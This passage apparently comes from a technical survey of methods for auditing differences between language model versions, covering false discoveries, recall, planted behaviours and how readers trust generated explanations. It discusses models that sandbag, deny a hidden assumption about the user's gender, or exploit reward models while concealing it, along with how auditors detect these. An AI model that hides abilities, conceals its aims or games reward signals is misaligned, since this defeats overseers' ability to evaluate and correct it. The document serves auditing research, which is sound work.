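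One remedy is to collect several answers per prompt and check whether the models differ from each other more than each differs from itself. If the total number of answers is fixed, this means using fewer prompts. An auditor who can collect 1,000 answers from each model can use 1,000 prompts once each or 200 prompts five times each. If a difference appears on one prompt in 200, a set of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of including at least one such prompt, and a set of 200 has a 63% chance.

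*What's the Difference?* (Hedderich et al., 2025) presents Spotlight, a tool designed for this problem. It uses data mining to find patterns of tokens that differ systematically between two sets of outputs, not just because of random sampling. A person then interprets the patterns. This leaves less room for invention than a free description does, because the person starts from words that are in the outputs. However, a difference in honesty or accuracy may not leave any consistent pattern of words.

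Showing the describer more answers doesn't seem to help much. Pope and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 answers from each model and found little systematic effect on how many hypotheses passed. Testing the hypotheses on held-out data and correcting for the number tested is more useful.

Correcting for multiple tests makes weak differences harder to find. By Pope and colleagues' planning figures, an 80% chance of detecting a hypothesis with an AUC of 0.62 requires 144 judged answers in a single test at the 5% level, but 412 under the strictest limit for 135 hypotheses. With fewer answers, the auditor avoids false positives but misses more real differences.

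### Comparing a model with itself

The most direct test for invented differences is to run the whole method on two copies of one model. The copies should have the same settings and generate their answers separately, and the describer shouldn't be told that they are copies. Every difference in the final report is then a false positive. An auditor who has only saved answers from two different models can run a similar test by tossing a coin for each prompt to decide which answer to label A. This removes any consistent difference between A and B, so any that the describer still reports is invented or based on chance variation.

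Google DeepMind's agent reported few false differences between identical models, but even a low error rate produces false findings over many runs. If the rate were 5%, the significance level in the agent's instructions, 50 runs on identical models would produce two or three false findings on average. It also takes many runs to show that the rate is low. Even if none of 50 runs reported a difference, the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

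Comparing a model with a copy of itself can't reveal every source of error. The two copies write answers of the same average length, so a judge that rates longer answers as more thorough will pass this test and then mislead the auditor about two models whose answers do differ in length. A second test should use a pair with one known, harmless difference. For example, the auditor could compare a model's answers with versions rewritten to be 10% longer. A report that the longer answers are more honest would be wrong.

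Pope and colleagues claim that their pipeline "does not hallucinate differences when effects are absent". Their main evidence is that none of the 135 hypotheses on Persona prompts passed for the model trained to forget Harry Potter. But the two models compared were not identical, since the same pipeline validated an average of ten differences between them on BOLD, the set of unfinished Wikipedia sentences. GPT-5 also wrote all 135 hypotheses, so the result is evidence about the test that rejected them, not about the describer.

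Zero is also the expected result, because if all 135 hypotheses were false, the correction would let any of them pass in only about 5% of runs. The result therefore shows that the test worked as intended in this case, for example that the judge had no accidental clue to which model wrote each answer. Running two copies through a method with no such correction, like an agent that judges its own findings, would be more informative.

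The average AUC is stronger evidence against the hypotheses than the fact that none of them passed the test. A test with 400 answers per hypothesis would usually miss a true AUC of 0.55, so hypotheses that described real but weak differences could all have failed. But the average AUC over the 135 hypotheses was 0.50, based on about 54,000 judgements per run, and it would have been higher if most of them had described even a weak difference. So these hypotheses were mostly wrong. The models could still differ on Persona prompts in some way that GPT-5 didn't describe.

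### Adapters that report their training data

Introspection adapters make a fine-tuned model describe its own behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues report that when a model lacks the behaviours in the adapter's training data, the adapter often makes it claim some of them anyway. This happens most with the original model, before any fine-tuning, where many of the reported behaviours come from the adapter's training data.

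The adapter's training probably explains this. Every model in its training data has a planted behaviour, so the correct answer is never "none". When Shenoy and colleagues tested the models with rare quirks, some never showed their quirk. The team kept these models because removing them made no clear difference to the results, but training on them may have taught the adapter to report behaviour that a model doesn't show.

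A single report that a model is sandbagging, which means hiding an ability, is weak evidence that it is. The team applied an adapter to two sandbagging models from a UK AI Security Institute auditing game, in which ten other detection methods had failed to identify the sandbaggers reliably. The adapter's reports didn't match the specific behaviour of either model, so the team counted any claim of sandbagging. Such claims appeared in 33.0% of responses from the two sandbaggers and 15.8% of those from comparable models that don't sandbag.

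Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model sandbags, and one response says that it does. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would sandbag and 33 of those would say so. Of the other 900, about 142 would say so too. The probability that the model really sandbags is therefore

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.330}{0.10 \times 0.330 + 0.90 \times 0.158} \approx 0.19.$$

The report raises the probability from 10% to about 19%, so the claim is still probably false. A response that doesn't mention sandbagging lowers the probability only to about 8%.

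Repeated responses from one model are probably not independent evidence, because they all come from the same weights and the same adapter. If five responses in a row claimed sandbagging and each were independent evidence, the probability of sandbagging would rise to 82%. In the opposite extreme, 15.8% of innocent models and 33.0% of sandbaggers would make the claim every time, and the rest never would. The probability would then stay at 19% however often the auditor asked. The true probability is probably between these two figures, but the average rates aren't enough to determine where.

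It is better to treat the whole model as one observation. The auditor asks a fixed set of questions, calculates how often the model claims to sandbag, and compares this rate with the rates for many models known not to sandbag. If a model that does not sandbag is no different from the 50 models it is compared with, it has about a 2% chance of having the highest rate. Flagging a model only when it has the highest rate would prevent most false alarms, but it would also miss any sandbagging model that makes the claim less often than one of the comparison models.

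Shenoy and colleagues included sandbagging models in this adapter's training because this improved its results on the two sandbaggers, but it may also have made false claims of sandbagging more common. Adding harmless models might reduce these false claims, but it also suppresses correct reports of harmful behaviour. The team suggests that future adapters could learn to express uncertainty or decline to answer.

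### How confident an activation oracle should be

Activation oracles also give answers without any sign of how reliable they are. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tests whether an auditor can tell the right answers from the wrong ones. It uses four oracles, with target models that each hide one of 20 secret words. The oracles were right on 17% to 65% of the samples, depending on the oracle and method.

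A confidence score is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. The team tried five ways to get such a score. In the table, the AUC compares the scores of correct and wrong answers, and the calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers. The ranges show the spread across the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence score | AUC | Calibration error |
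|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of the 20 candidate words | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probability of the oracle's own answer | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| A number the oracle writes | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |

Asking the oracle how confident it is does not help the auditor tell correct answers from wrong ones. For a model hiding the word "blue", one oracle gave 100% confidence to both a correct answer and a wrong one. Scoring the same answers by agreement among samples gave the correct one 75% and the wrong one 10%. The auditor can improve the agreement score by adjusting how random the samples are, which takes only five secret words with known answers.

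Scoring the 20 candidate words also made the oracles more accurate. The Gemma 2 9B oracle's accuracy rose from 22% to 59%. When the oracles answered in free text, their wrong answers were mostly generic words such as "secret" or "password", often copied from the question. When they could choose only among the candidates, they found the right word in a third to a half of these cases.

But this method needs a complete list of possible answers. It always returns an answer from the list, so it is wrong whenever the true answer is missing. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour doesn't have such a list. Torrielli and colleagues consider the case without a list the most important for auditing, and suggest using agreement or the probability of the answer to decide which answers to check by hand first. Their experiments concern secret words, so an auditor would need to test these scores again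 before using them on descriptions of how two models differ.

A confidence threshold also discards correct answers. When the oracle chooses among the candidates, at least 90% of the answers in its most confident half are right. For Qwen3 8B, which is right 65% of the time, keeping only that half could discard up to about 30% of the correct answers.

### Real differences with the wrong scope

A describer can find a real difference and still apply it to the wrong cases, as in the finding about Python indentation. Testing similar prompts without the suspected trigger helps, but it leaves an agent with only ten turns fewer chances to find other differences.

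Words such as "always" and "never" also make a claim broader. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Flash meets an exact word or character limit "every single time". If this were based on 20 successes in 20 attempts, the model could still fail as often as one time in seven. Reporting the number of successes and attempts would preserve the finding without exaggerating it.

An auditor could instead require every hypothesis to hold across all groups of prompts. This would remove many claims that are too broad, but it would also remove real differences that appear on only one subject.

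A description can also attribute a real difference to the wrong model. Pope and colleagues noticed that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, GPT-5 sometimes described the models' errors so ambiguously that the judge matched the answers to the wrong models. Their test keeps only hypotheses with an AUC reliably above 0.5, so it rejects these descriptions, which prevents a false report but also misses the real difference. An auditor could look for hypotheses with an AUC well below 0.5, reword them and test them on new answers.

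### True observations with false causes

Google DeepMind's agent reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has a more permissive safety filter than Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. It had seen the newer model comply with some unsafe requests and explain its refusals in more detail, but it had not observed a filter. The change in behavior could equally come from the model's training. The agent also reported that the older model ends every response with an extra line break, even when told not to. The software that delivers the answers may add the line break, in which case the observation is correct but the model isn't the cause.

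The set-up of a comparison can also cause a difference. Pope and colleagues limited answers to 112 tokens to save memory and money. They let the model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning write up to 196 tokens of reasoning first, then removed the reasoning. If the model hadn't finished reasoning within that limit, it may have continued in its answer. The hypotheses that this model analyses prompts step by step could therefore partly reflect the reasoning limit. Repeating a sample of the comparisons with a much higher limit would test this, but each answer would cost more.

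Pope and colleagues label some of their explanations as guesses. For example, the model with ten edited facts often turned prompts into questionnaires with rating scales and diagnostic labels, and they suspect that the question format of the edits caused this. An auditor could test this by making the same ten edits with plain statements and checking whether the questionnaires disappear.

When such an experiment is too expensive, the auditor should remove the cause from the hypothesis and keep the observation. The auditor should then test the shorter hypothesis separately, possibly with more answers, because the removed words may have helped the judge.

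## Differences that the description leaves out

An omitted difference is harder for a reader to catch than a doubtful claim about a cause, because the report contains no statement about it to question. Every statement in a report can be true even though the report leaves out a difference that should have delayed a release.

The scores that researchers usually publish don't reveal this. Accuracy, acceptance rate, AUC and the false discovery rate all describe the hypotheses that a method reported. Omissions lower a different quantity, the recall:

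$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{real differences reported}}{\text{all real differences}}.$$

Nobody knows how many true differences exist between two real models, so nobody can calculate what share of them a method found. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their scores whether a method missed a true difference. A method can raise its average accuracy by dropping its least certain hypotheses, some of which may be true.

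A simulation test penalises omissions only in proportion to the number of inputs they affect. If a description leaves out a difference that affects one test input in 1,000, the omission lowers a reader's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

An auditor can roughly estimate how many differences are missing by running two methods and counting the overlap, as ecologists do to estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose one method finds 20 real differences and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second method found half of the first one's differences. If it also found half of all differences, its 15 imply a total of about 30. The two methods found 25 between them, so about five are missing. But this assumes that every difference is equally easy to find. A difference that one method misses is often hard for the other to find too, so the number missing is probably higher.

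### A model that assumes its user is a woman

Three methods failed to find one planted difference. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to act as if it knew the user's gender while denying that it did. They used 500 first-person questions on subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that suited a user of one gender. They also added ten times as many unrelated conversations from Alpaca, an older public dataset. Without these, the model's activations might have contained obvious traces of the secret.

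The training worked. On two-option questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender, the model did about as well as the original Gemma did when the team told it the gender. Kempf and colleagues also confirmed that the version trained to assume a woman does so on questions such as what to wear to a wedding. But when they compared it with the original on WildChat prompts, their two pipelines reported other differences:

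| Pipeline | Reported difference | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Fine-tuned model gives much shorter answers | 97.3% | 83.0% |
| Language model | Fine-tuned model repeats itself | 94.1% | 13.6% |
| Language model | Fine-tuned model makes up facts | 72.0% | 26.5% |
| SAE | Original explains things in a more structured way | 97.9% | 86.8% |
| SAE | Fine-tuned model writes repetitive or nonsensical text | 88.6% | 7.0% |

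Google DeepMind's agent, which wrote its own prompts, also found that the fine-tuned model gives short, plain answers, is less likely to mention that it is an AI when a user asks about something dangerous, and leaves out the working for logic puzzles. The findings that the team checked seemed true. The pipelines also did well by the usual scores.

Kempf and colleagues then investigated the missed difference. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to bring out an assumption about gender, and only 57 scored at least 4 out of 5. They collected 200 answers to each of these 57 prompts from each model. Two judges found that both models assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of answers, with no significant difference between the models. A larger test, with 513 of the most suitable prompts from a pool of almost 20,000, gave the same result.

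At these rates, the pipelines had very little evidence to use. Each model answered each prompt once in the main experiment, so a rate below 7% on 57 suitable prompts gives at most about four answers per model that assume a woman. The original model produced about as many of these answers as the fine-tuned one.

Both judges found a slightly higher overall rate in the original model, which surprised the team. The original model writes longer answers, so it may have more room for a phrase such as "especially for women". The fine-tuning questions were also about the user personally, while many WildChat prompts ask for a text that someone else will read. When asked for an article on staying safe in Morocco, the fine-tuned model assumed a female reader in only 30% of its answers.

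### A weak method or a bad test model

Kempf and colleagues think the case shows a limit of methods that use only outputs, and that access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption. Google DeepMind instead blames the test model, because it suspects that fine-tuning leaves many model organisms slightly "lobotomized", with side effects that are easier to notice than the planted behaviour.

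Each explanation fits one of the methods better. The pipelines depended on WildChat prompts, which hardly brought out the assumption, so they would probably have missed it even if the fine-tuned model had kept Gemma's usual style. The agent could have asked about wedding clothes. But it reports one difference per run, and the changes in length and formatting appear on almost any prompt, so it had little reason to keep looking.

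The side effects may come from the Alpaca data, which made up about 90% of the fine-tuning examples and has mostly short, plain answers. To test this, the team could fine-tune another copy of Gemma on the Alpaca data alone and compare the gender model with that copy. Any change in style common to both would not show up as a difference. The team could also avoid the problem by having the original Gemma write the answers to the unrelated prompts. Google DeepMind suggests using its agent while building a model organism, to keep the organism as close as possible to the original model.

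A better test model would make the methods easier to judge, but it wouldn't make them better at auditing real updates, which also change length, formatting and tone at once, as the Gemini preview did. A method that finds a hidden assumption only when nothing else has changed will miss most hidden assumptions in new releases.

### What access to activations adds

An auditor can read the user's gender from the fine-tuned model's activations, at least when told to look for it. Cywiński and colleagues used a small language model as the auditor and gave it one answer from the gender model, along with words or feature labels extracted from the gender model's activations. They told the auditor that the gender model knew the user's gender and asked it to choose between male and female. The auditor did better with the extra information than with the answer alone. The same kind of information from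 the original Gemma didn't help, so the signal must have come from the fine-tuning.

Karvonen and colleagues' activation oracle did better still, but they also asked about gender directly. Its accuracy depended on the training set-up too. A version trained only on questions about hidden instructions was right 91% of the time with the best learning rate (the size of each training step) and 65% with the second best. The team could tell which learning rate was better because they knew the correct answers, which an auditor of a real model wouldn't know.

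The best method also varies with the prompt. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) compared an activation oracle, an SAE and its own method, HARP, which looks up the stored entries closest to a model's activation. The oracle did best when the prompt asked about the user directly, and HARP did best on general questions whose answers depend on gender. The SAE was right 58% of the time on the direct prompts, compared with 50% for guessing.

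Cywiński and colleagues also tried writing the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. The auditor could then identify the gender more than 90% of the time from outputs alone, without activations. So the pipelines missed the assumption more because they used ordinary prompts and were given no reason to test for gender than because they had access only to outputs.

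A method that describes activations without needing a specific question would be more useful to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, the natural language autoencoder, which has two parts that are trained together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain.

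The team subtracted the original model's activations from a fine-tuned model's and had the first part describe the result. For most of the models that hide a secret word, the description contained the word. The most informative activations came from the text before the user's message, such as the standard instruction to be helpful. These activations are the same whatever the user asks, so the method doesn't depend on finding the right prompt. It might therefore also reveal a model's permanent assumption about the user, although the team didn't try it on the gender models. It would probably work less well on behaviour that starts only when the user's message contains a trigger.

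### Behaviours that the prompts don't trigger

If a behaviour appears on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent prompts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A behaviour that occurs on 1% of prompts has about a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 50 prompts. One appearance may not be enough, because a describer that looks for patterns needs several examples, so the last column of the table gives the chance of at least five appearances.

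| Share of prompts with the behaviour | At least once in 50 | At least once in 1,000 | At least five times in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 63% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% | almost 0% |

If a method needs five examples of a behaviour, 1,000 prompts will almost always provide enough when the behaviour occurs on 1% of prompts, and almost never when it occurs on 0.1%. Collecting more answers to the same prompts makes little difference if the behaviour depends on the prompt. The gender follow-up collected 200 answers per prompt, which gave precise rates for its 57 prompts but no information about other prompts.

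The same formula sets a limit on what an auditor may have missed. If a behaviour appears on none of 1,000 prompts, the largest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one for which

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.3\%$. For a service with a million conversations a day, that still allows up to 3,000 cases daily.

Even this limit holds only if the prompts are independent and the judge recognises the behaviour whenever it appears. If the 1,000 prompts are 200 questions in five wordings each, and the wording doesn't affect whether the behaviour appears, the limit is about 1.5%. If the judge catches only half of the cases, the limit doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. The limit also applies only to the population the prompts came from, so finding no cases on WildChat prompts doesn't establish a limit on how often a bank's customers will see the behaviour.

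In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope and colleagues warn that their pipeline may miss rare failures and deliberately provoked ones, because it tests typical answers. Its results also depend on the choice of prompts. For example, the model trained to forget Harry Potter differed measurably on unfinished Wikipedia sentences but not on Persona prompts. They suggest shifting the prompts during the search towards subjects on which the models differ more. This should help when a weak difference on one subject leads to a stronger one on a related subject, but it won't help with a trigger such as a secret code, because prompts containing almost the right code show no difference.

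### Rare behaviours lost in processing

A behaviour can appear in the collected answers and still not reach the report. In the language-model pipeline that Kempf and colleagues tested, the describer first has to identify the behaviour in a single pair of answers. The pipeline then groups similar descriptions with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds clusters of nearby points and can leave isolated points out as noise. A behaviour that appears in two of 1,000 answers yields at most two descriptions, which HDBSCAN will probably leave out.

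Differences in wording make this worse. The gender assumption might appear in one answer as a recommended dress, in another as a warning about walking alone, and in a third as advice about pregnancy. A describer that is given one pair at a time could label these as differences in clothing, safety and health. They would then fall into three clusters, and the assumption about the user would be missing from all three summaries.

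The SAE pipeline loses rare behaviours at a different step, when it shortens its list to the features whose frequencies differ most. A behaviour that appears in 1% of one model's answers and none of the other's gives a difference of only one percentage point. If one model also writes much shorter answers, many common features may differ by far more than that and fill the list.

Methods that use activations have a similar weakness. According to *Delta-Crosscoder*, a standard crosscoder neglects rare, small changes because they add little to the error it is trained to reduce.

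An auditor can recover some of these differences by keeping the descriptions that the pipeline discards. A second language model can search them for serious differences, however rare, and an agent can then write prompts to test whether those differences recur. Most of these leads will come from chance variation, so they need the same held-out tests as any other hypothesis.

### Large differences that hide small ones

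Even when a pipeline finds a rare but important difference, readers may overlook it. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the finding about shorter answers applied to 413 of the 500 held-out prompts, while the finding about harmful advice applied to only 17. A report sorted by frequency would list harmful advice near the bottom, and a summary of the main differences might leave it out.

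Ranking hypotheses by interest as well as frequency helps with this, since the judges rated harmful advice as more interesting than short answers. But ranking can't recover a difference that the describer omitted because it described the change in style instead.

To reduce that risk, an auditor can remove the known differences and run the comparison again. A language model could rewrite both models' answers to the same length and format before the describer compares them. The rewriting might remove a subtle difference or add one, so the auditor should check any new finding against the original answers. A simpler option is to tell the describer to look for differences not yet found, as Pope and colleagues do, though more of its hypotheses then fail.

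### Symptoms without their common source

A report can list many true differences but omit what connects them. Shenoy and colleagues tested an introspection adapter on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit reward models and to hide that it did so. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and it may have biases, such as preferring answers with a certain feature even when that feature doesn't improve them. The tested model had 52 known behaviours, all of which served the same aim of getting high scores.

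The team asked the model 100 general questions about itself. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two without the adapter. One of the 16 was a behaviour it had generalised to rather than learned directly. But it never reported that it was trying to get high scores from reward models.

The recall here is 31% if each behaviour counts as a separate difference and zero if only the aim counts. The aim matters more to a developer, because removing the 16 reported behaviours one by one would leave 36 others, along with a tendency that could produce new ones.

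The omission may arise because Shenoy and colleagues trained the adapter to report one behaviour per model, so it had no examples of an aim that explains many behaviours. To look for such an aim, an auditor could give half of the reported behaviours to a language model and ask for a common explanation. The explanation is useful only if it predicts the other half, or new behaviours that the auditor can test. "The model wants to please" would fit almost any list, whereas "the model adds whatever reward models overrate" makes predictions that could fail.

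### Planting differences to measure what a method misses

The 52 behaviours were countable because someone had planted them. An auditor can use the same idea to estimate a method's recall by planting differences that vary in how rare they are, then running the whole method without telling it what to look for. Suppose an auditor plants 20 differences at each of three rates, one at a time, and gets these results:

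| Share of prompts with the planted difference | Found | Plausible range for recall (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 of 20 | 68–99% |
| 1% | 9 of 20 | 23–68% |
| 0.1% | 0 of 20 | 0–17% |

If the method then finds nothing worrying in a real comparison, the auditor has fairly good evidence against differences like those in the first row, but almost none against differences like those in the last. The ranges are wide because 20 is a small number, but they are still more informative than a score that covers only what the method reported.

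Few published tests vary the rarity of a behaviour in this way. Pope and colleagues planted 36 personas that applied to every prompt, so recovering all of them is little evidence about rare behaviours. Google DeepMind came closer with triggers that fitted anywhere from none to all 50 of its seed prompts, but an agent that writes its own prompts can change how often a trigger appears as it searches.

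Auditors should ideally plant the differences in one of the two models they want to compare. A test on two otherwise identical models will probably overstate recall, because there are no changes in style for the describer to report instead. Google DeepMind's technique of adding an instruction only when a prompt contains the trigger would work for this. The planted differences should also vary in kind, because a method that always detects French may still miss a small change in how a model treats women.

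### Why planted differences may be easier to find

A method may have higher recall on planted differences than on natural ones. Cywiński and colleagues found that the way a test model is built strongly affects the results. In an earlier draft of their paper, they fine-tuned models without mixing in unrelated conversations, and methods that read activations were unrealistically good at finding the secret words. After they added the conversations, every method they tried was largely ineffective on those models when the prompts asked for the secret directly.

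*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* therefore recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. But the gender model shows that the unrelated data may introduce conspicuous changes of its own. Both problems come from adding a behaviour in one short round of training. Developers usually train models in several stages with many goals, and Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets arising from such training could be spread more widely through the model and be harder to extract.

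Results also vary with the kind of planted behaviour. The natural language autoencoders recovered most of the secret words. On models trained to give harmful advice, they did better than a method without access to activations but worse than the best existing methods. A general tendency to give bad advice is harder to describe in a few words than a secret word, which is a single concept. Many natural differences are probably more like the general tendency.

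*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested subtracting activations on narrow fine-tuning, not on behaviours with a trigger. Researchers score the main weight-based method for triggered behaviours by how many suspicious inputs it flags at a fixed false-alarm rate, but they score subtraction by how well an agent describes the whole model. An auditor therefore can't use the published numbers to decide which method would miss less.

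Researchers also tend to plant behaviours that they can state in a sentence, because they need a correct answer to grade against. Natural differences are not chosen for being easy to state. However, many model organisms are trained to deny their planted behaviour, which doesn't happen with accidental side effects, so some natural differences may be easier to find than planted ones.

Testing the method on past releases is more realistic. When users or researchers discover an unexpected change in a model, an auditor can run the method on the versions before and after the change and check whether the description mentions it. The describer's training data must not include information about the discovery. This test covers only differences that somebody eventually noticed.

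## Writing and reading an audit report that uses generated descriptions

The people who decide whether to release a model usually read an auditor's report, not the tests behind it. Findings written by a language model will read fluently whether or not they are right. Experiments on explanations of single predictions suggest that fluent text can make readers trust a model more without making them much better at judging it.

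### How readers respond to fluent explanations

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people made 20 predictions each. Half predicted whether a secondary school student would pass a course, and the other half predicted whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the rest also saw GPT-4o's explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

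Marusich and colleagues expected persuasive explanations to lower accuracy, but the explanations made no measurable difference to how often people were right. People did follow GPT-4o's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. An exploratory analysis suggests that this didn't improve accuracy because much of the extra trust went to wrong predictions.

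*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with language models instead of human readers. A forecasting model predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote explanations of the forecasts. The same two language models then did several tasks as readers, with and without the explanations. The table gives the share of correct answers.

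| Reader's task | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a normal forecast as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise a forecast from false inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

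Only the difference in the last row is too large to be explained by chance. The experiments covered just 60 weeks, so they can't rule out a gain of several percentage points on the other tasks.

For the last row, the team gave the forecasting model false figures for earlier weeks, too low in the cold season and too high in the warm season. The explanations presented the resulting forecasts as sensible, and readers caught half as many of them. But readers also accepted more of the normal forecasts, and in both cases the explanations roughly tripled the odds that they answered "reliable". The explanations seem to have made readers less suspicious in general, rather than worse at telling good forecasts from bad ones.

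Lukassen and colleagues also claim that the explanations raised readers' confidence, though the differences are small. In the second experiment, average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with an explanation of a different week. The increase for the wrong explanation narrowly missed statistical significance. If that increase is real, readers' confidence depends more on whether there is an explanation than on its content.

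In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. The 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. When they could read GPT-4's explanation of its answer to a related question, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The paper reports the increase in accuracy as a gain, but it amounts to 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be chance. Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. Sometimes a plausible but irrelevant detail led a participant to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The people who tested SLED's descriptions likewise rated them highly but got more than a third of the cases wrong.

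*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which language models were told to argue for a wrong answer to each of 500 commonsense questions. Crowd workers rated how convincing the wrong answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading an explanation. GPT-4's explanations raised the average from 2.96 to 3.53. Explanations from Claude and GPT-3.5 raised it by 0.10 or less, from starting points of 3.66 and 3.74. The starting ratings should have been about equal, since nobody had seen an explanation yet, so differences between raters may be larger than the effect. A describer that has to name a difference between two identical models is in much the same position as a model told to argue for a wrong answer, even though the auditor hasn't asked it to defend a falsehood.

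Other evidence is more favourable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, models' explanations of their own answers helped predictors more than explanations written by a different model, even when that model was stronger. In an audit, a different model usually writes the descriptions, so they may help less. Marusich and colleagues cite one study in which people understood a model's reasoning much better from a written story than from numerical output, and another in which explanations improved people's decisions about picking mushrooms.

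None of these experiments tested a report on two models, but they are still a good reason to print counts and actual answers beside every generated sentence so that readers can check it.

### An invented audit from start to finish

The following audit and all its numbers are invented. An online shop has two versions, 4.1 and 4.2, of a model that answers customers' messages. Both score 86% on the shop's benchmark, and the shop wants to know what would change if it switched to 4.2.

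The auditor draws 1,000 customer messages at random from the previous month and collects one answer to each from both versions. The describer sees the answers to 500 messages, and the other 500 are held-out data. The describer proposes 40 hypotheses, which the auditor reduces as follows:

| Stage | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|
| Proposed by the describer | 40 |
| Supported by the answers the describer saw | 33 |
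| p-value below 0.05 on the held-out messages | 22 |
| Passed the Benjamini–Hochberg correction | 18 |
| Left after merging duplicates | 12 |
| Left after direct counts | 11 |

The correction covers the 33 hypotheses that reached the held-out test. At a false discovery rate of 5%, about one of the 18 that pass could still be false.

The auditor drops the hypothesis that version 4.2 apologises more often, because a direct count doesn't support it. The hypothesis had passed easily with the judge, which found a difference on 310 of the 500 held-out messages and picked 4.2 in 186 of them. But a search for "sorry" and similar words finds them in 41% of 4.1's answers and 40% of 4.2's. A search can miss unusual wording, so the auditor also reads 40 of the 4.2 answers that the judge picked. In 31 of them, the model expresses sympathy ("That must be frustrating") without apologising. The auditor could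 test a new hypothesis about sympathy, but would need new messages, because the idea came from these answers.

Another hypothesis is that version 4.2 promises refunds more readily. It has a frequency of 8% and an accuracy of 90%, since the judge saw a difference on 40 held-out messages and picked 4.2 on 36. When the auditor reads those 36 messages, 30 of them report a damaged item and include an order number. To find out whether both details matter, the auditor writes 150 follow-up prompts and counts how often each version promises a refund without saying that staff must approve it:

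| Follow-up prompts | Version 4.1 | Version 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged item, with an order number | 3 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| The same messages without the order number | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Late delivery, with an order number | 1 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

The original hypothesis was too broad because the versions differ clearly only when the customer reports damage and gives an order number. The auditor adds both conditions and tests the narrower hypothesis once on 500 new customer messages.

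The auditor also runs the whole method on two copies of version 4.1. The describer proposes 37 hypotheses, and none passes. Finally, a colleague plants three differences in a copy of version 4.2, affecting about 10%, 2% and 0.2% of messages, and the auditor compares that copy with 4.1 without knowing what the differences are. The method finds the first two but misses the third, where the model leaves out the usual safety warning when a customer mentions a swollen battery. One of the 500 messages the describer sees mentions a swollen battery. The describer writes a note about the missing warning, but the pipeline discards the note as noise because no other answer produces a similar one.

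One planted difference at each rate is too few to estimate recall, but the miss shows the shop a concrete example of a dangerous change that this audit could overlook.

### The wording of one finding

The invented audit's finding about refunds could look like this in the final report:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Finding | When a customer reports a damaged item and gives an order number, version 4.2 is more likely than version 4.1 to promise a refund without saying that staff must approve it. |
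| Frequency and accuracy | On 500 new customer messages, the judge saw this difference on 32 (a frequency of 6.4%). The promise came from 4.2 on 30 of the 32 (an accuracy of 94%). |
| Rates | 44 of the 500 messages met the conditions. Two people who didn't know which version wrote which answer found the promise in 31 of 4.2's answers and 3 of 4.1's. |
| Conditions tested | In follow-up prompts, 4.2 rarely made the promise when the order number was missing (4 of 50) or when the complaint was about a late delivery (3 of 50). |
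| Typical example | A customer's lamp arrived cracked. Version 4.2 wrote, "Your full refund is on its way." Version 4.1 wrote, "Our returns team will look at your photos and decide on a refund." |
| Counterexample | A customer's kettle arrived dented, and the message included the order number. Version 4.2 wrote that the returns team would decide. |
| Not known | Why 4.2 does this, and whether it also does so later in a conversation or in languages other than English |

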